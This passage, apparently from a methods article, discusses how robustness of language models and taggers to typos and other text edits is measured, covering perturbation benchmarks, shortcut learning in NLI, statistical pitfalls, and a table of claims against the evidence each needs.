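| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

These figures use the most harmful edit in each group, so they show the worst case rather than the effect of a typical edit. Choosing the lowest of several noisy scores also exaggerates the drop somewhat.

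A single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. *perturber* describes this figure as the rate at which two models change places, which is a much stronger claim. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap between two models with nearly equal scores is enough to change the ranking. How much the order changed depended on the edit. For quotation marks and line breaks, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no examples, but for extra spaces around punctuation or split words it was 0.87 to 0.91.

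Romanou and colleagues also estimate that the edits account for up to half of the variation in whether a model answers correctly. They ran each test once, so this share includes any chance variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound.

"Typo" can mean very different things in such studies. By default, Brittlebench's program gives each word a 50% chance of receiving a typo, while the developer's program changes one word per sentence. The two drops alone therefore can't show whether the language model or the tagger handles typos better. The catalogue in *perturber* avoids this confusion by listing simple typos, a more realistic version based on how people mistype, and a rewrite by a language model as separate edits. The order of edits also matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", but joining them first does not.

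A shared definition makes edits comparable but not necessarily valid. In a check with just six input texts, a language model judged that only 74% of *perturber*'s word-level edits kept the meaning. Another model judged that 99.8% of Brittlebench's riskiest edits kept the information needed to answer the question, which is an easier standard to meet. Neither check is enough for a tagger, because merging two words, for example, can leave a question answerable but its labels uncertain.

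Even a high score on validly edited text may have the wrong cause. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran a test in which a good reader ought to fail. They removed every noun from pairs of sentences and asked models whether one sentence followed from the other. They measured the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survived:

R = 100 × (edited score − chance) / (original score − chance)

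On MNLI, a widely used benchmark, models that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their advantage. On ANLI, a benchmark designed to be free of easy cues, they kept 14 to 29%. Memorisation of MNLI might explain the difference, but the researchers found no link between robustness and signs that a model had seen the text. They then built 368 new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, removing the small words that carry the cues, all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the cue-free items.

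Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on familiar benchmarks reflects shortcuts in the data. The new items support this well, although most had only one human labeller and the two styles also differed in length. The same paper shows the danger of running many tests. It made 80 comparisons between items whose source text had appeared in training data and items whose source text had not, and seven had intervals that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about four, and the seven differences were not all in the same direction, so the researchers rightly did not treat them as evidence of an effect.

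Taggers also use shortcuts. A tagger that has memorised "Baghdad" as a place will label it correctly however much the rest of the sentence changes, so it will look robust to every edit outside the name. Repeating the test with names that were not in the training data would reveal this. Comparing the tagger with a simple baseline also helps to show how much a fall in accuracy matters. In part-of-speech tagging, a program that gives each word its most common label already gets about 92% accuracy. If a tagger falls from 97% to 95% on the edited text while the baseline stays the same, it has lost two-fifths of its advantage over the baseline.

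### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Tagger A is better than tagger B on this kind of text | Paired difference on the same items, several seeds for each, and a gap larger than label errors could explain | One published score for each |
| The tagger has a particular weakness | A stress test with a matched control, a gap whose interval excludes zero, and labels checked by people | A low score on sentences chosen because taggers fail on them |
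| Memorised names cause the errors | Matched seen and unseen names in the same sentences | A lower score after swapping in unusual names |
| The tagger is robust to an edit | An upper limit below a margin fixed in advance, and proof that the edit reached the tagger | A non-significant drop |
| The tagger is robust to a list of edits | The same evidence for every edit on the list | A small average drop |
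| The tagger will miss 9.5% of names in use | Error rates from representative samples of each group, weighted by frequency in the user's text | The error rate on a stress test |
| Further training has removed a weakness | A newly built test of the same weakness, and no loss on the original test set | A better score on the remaining stress-test items |
| The tagger works on other sources | Labelled text from several of those sources | More text from the original source |
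| Confidence scores will catch the errors | A check on the new kind of text, since scores that work on company filings can fail on tweets | Good separation of right from wrong on familiar text |
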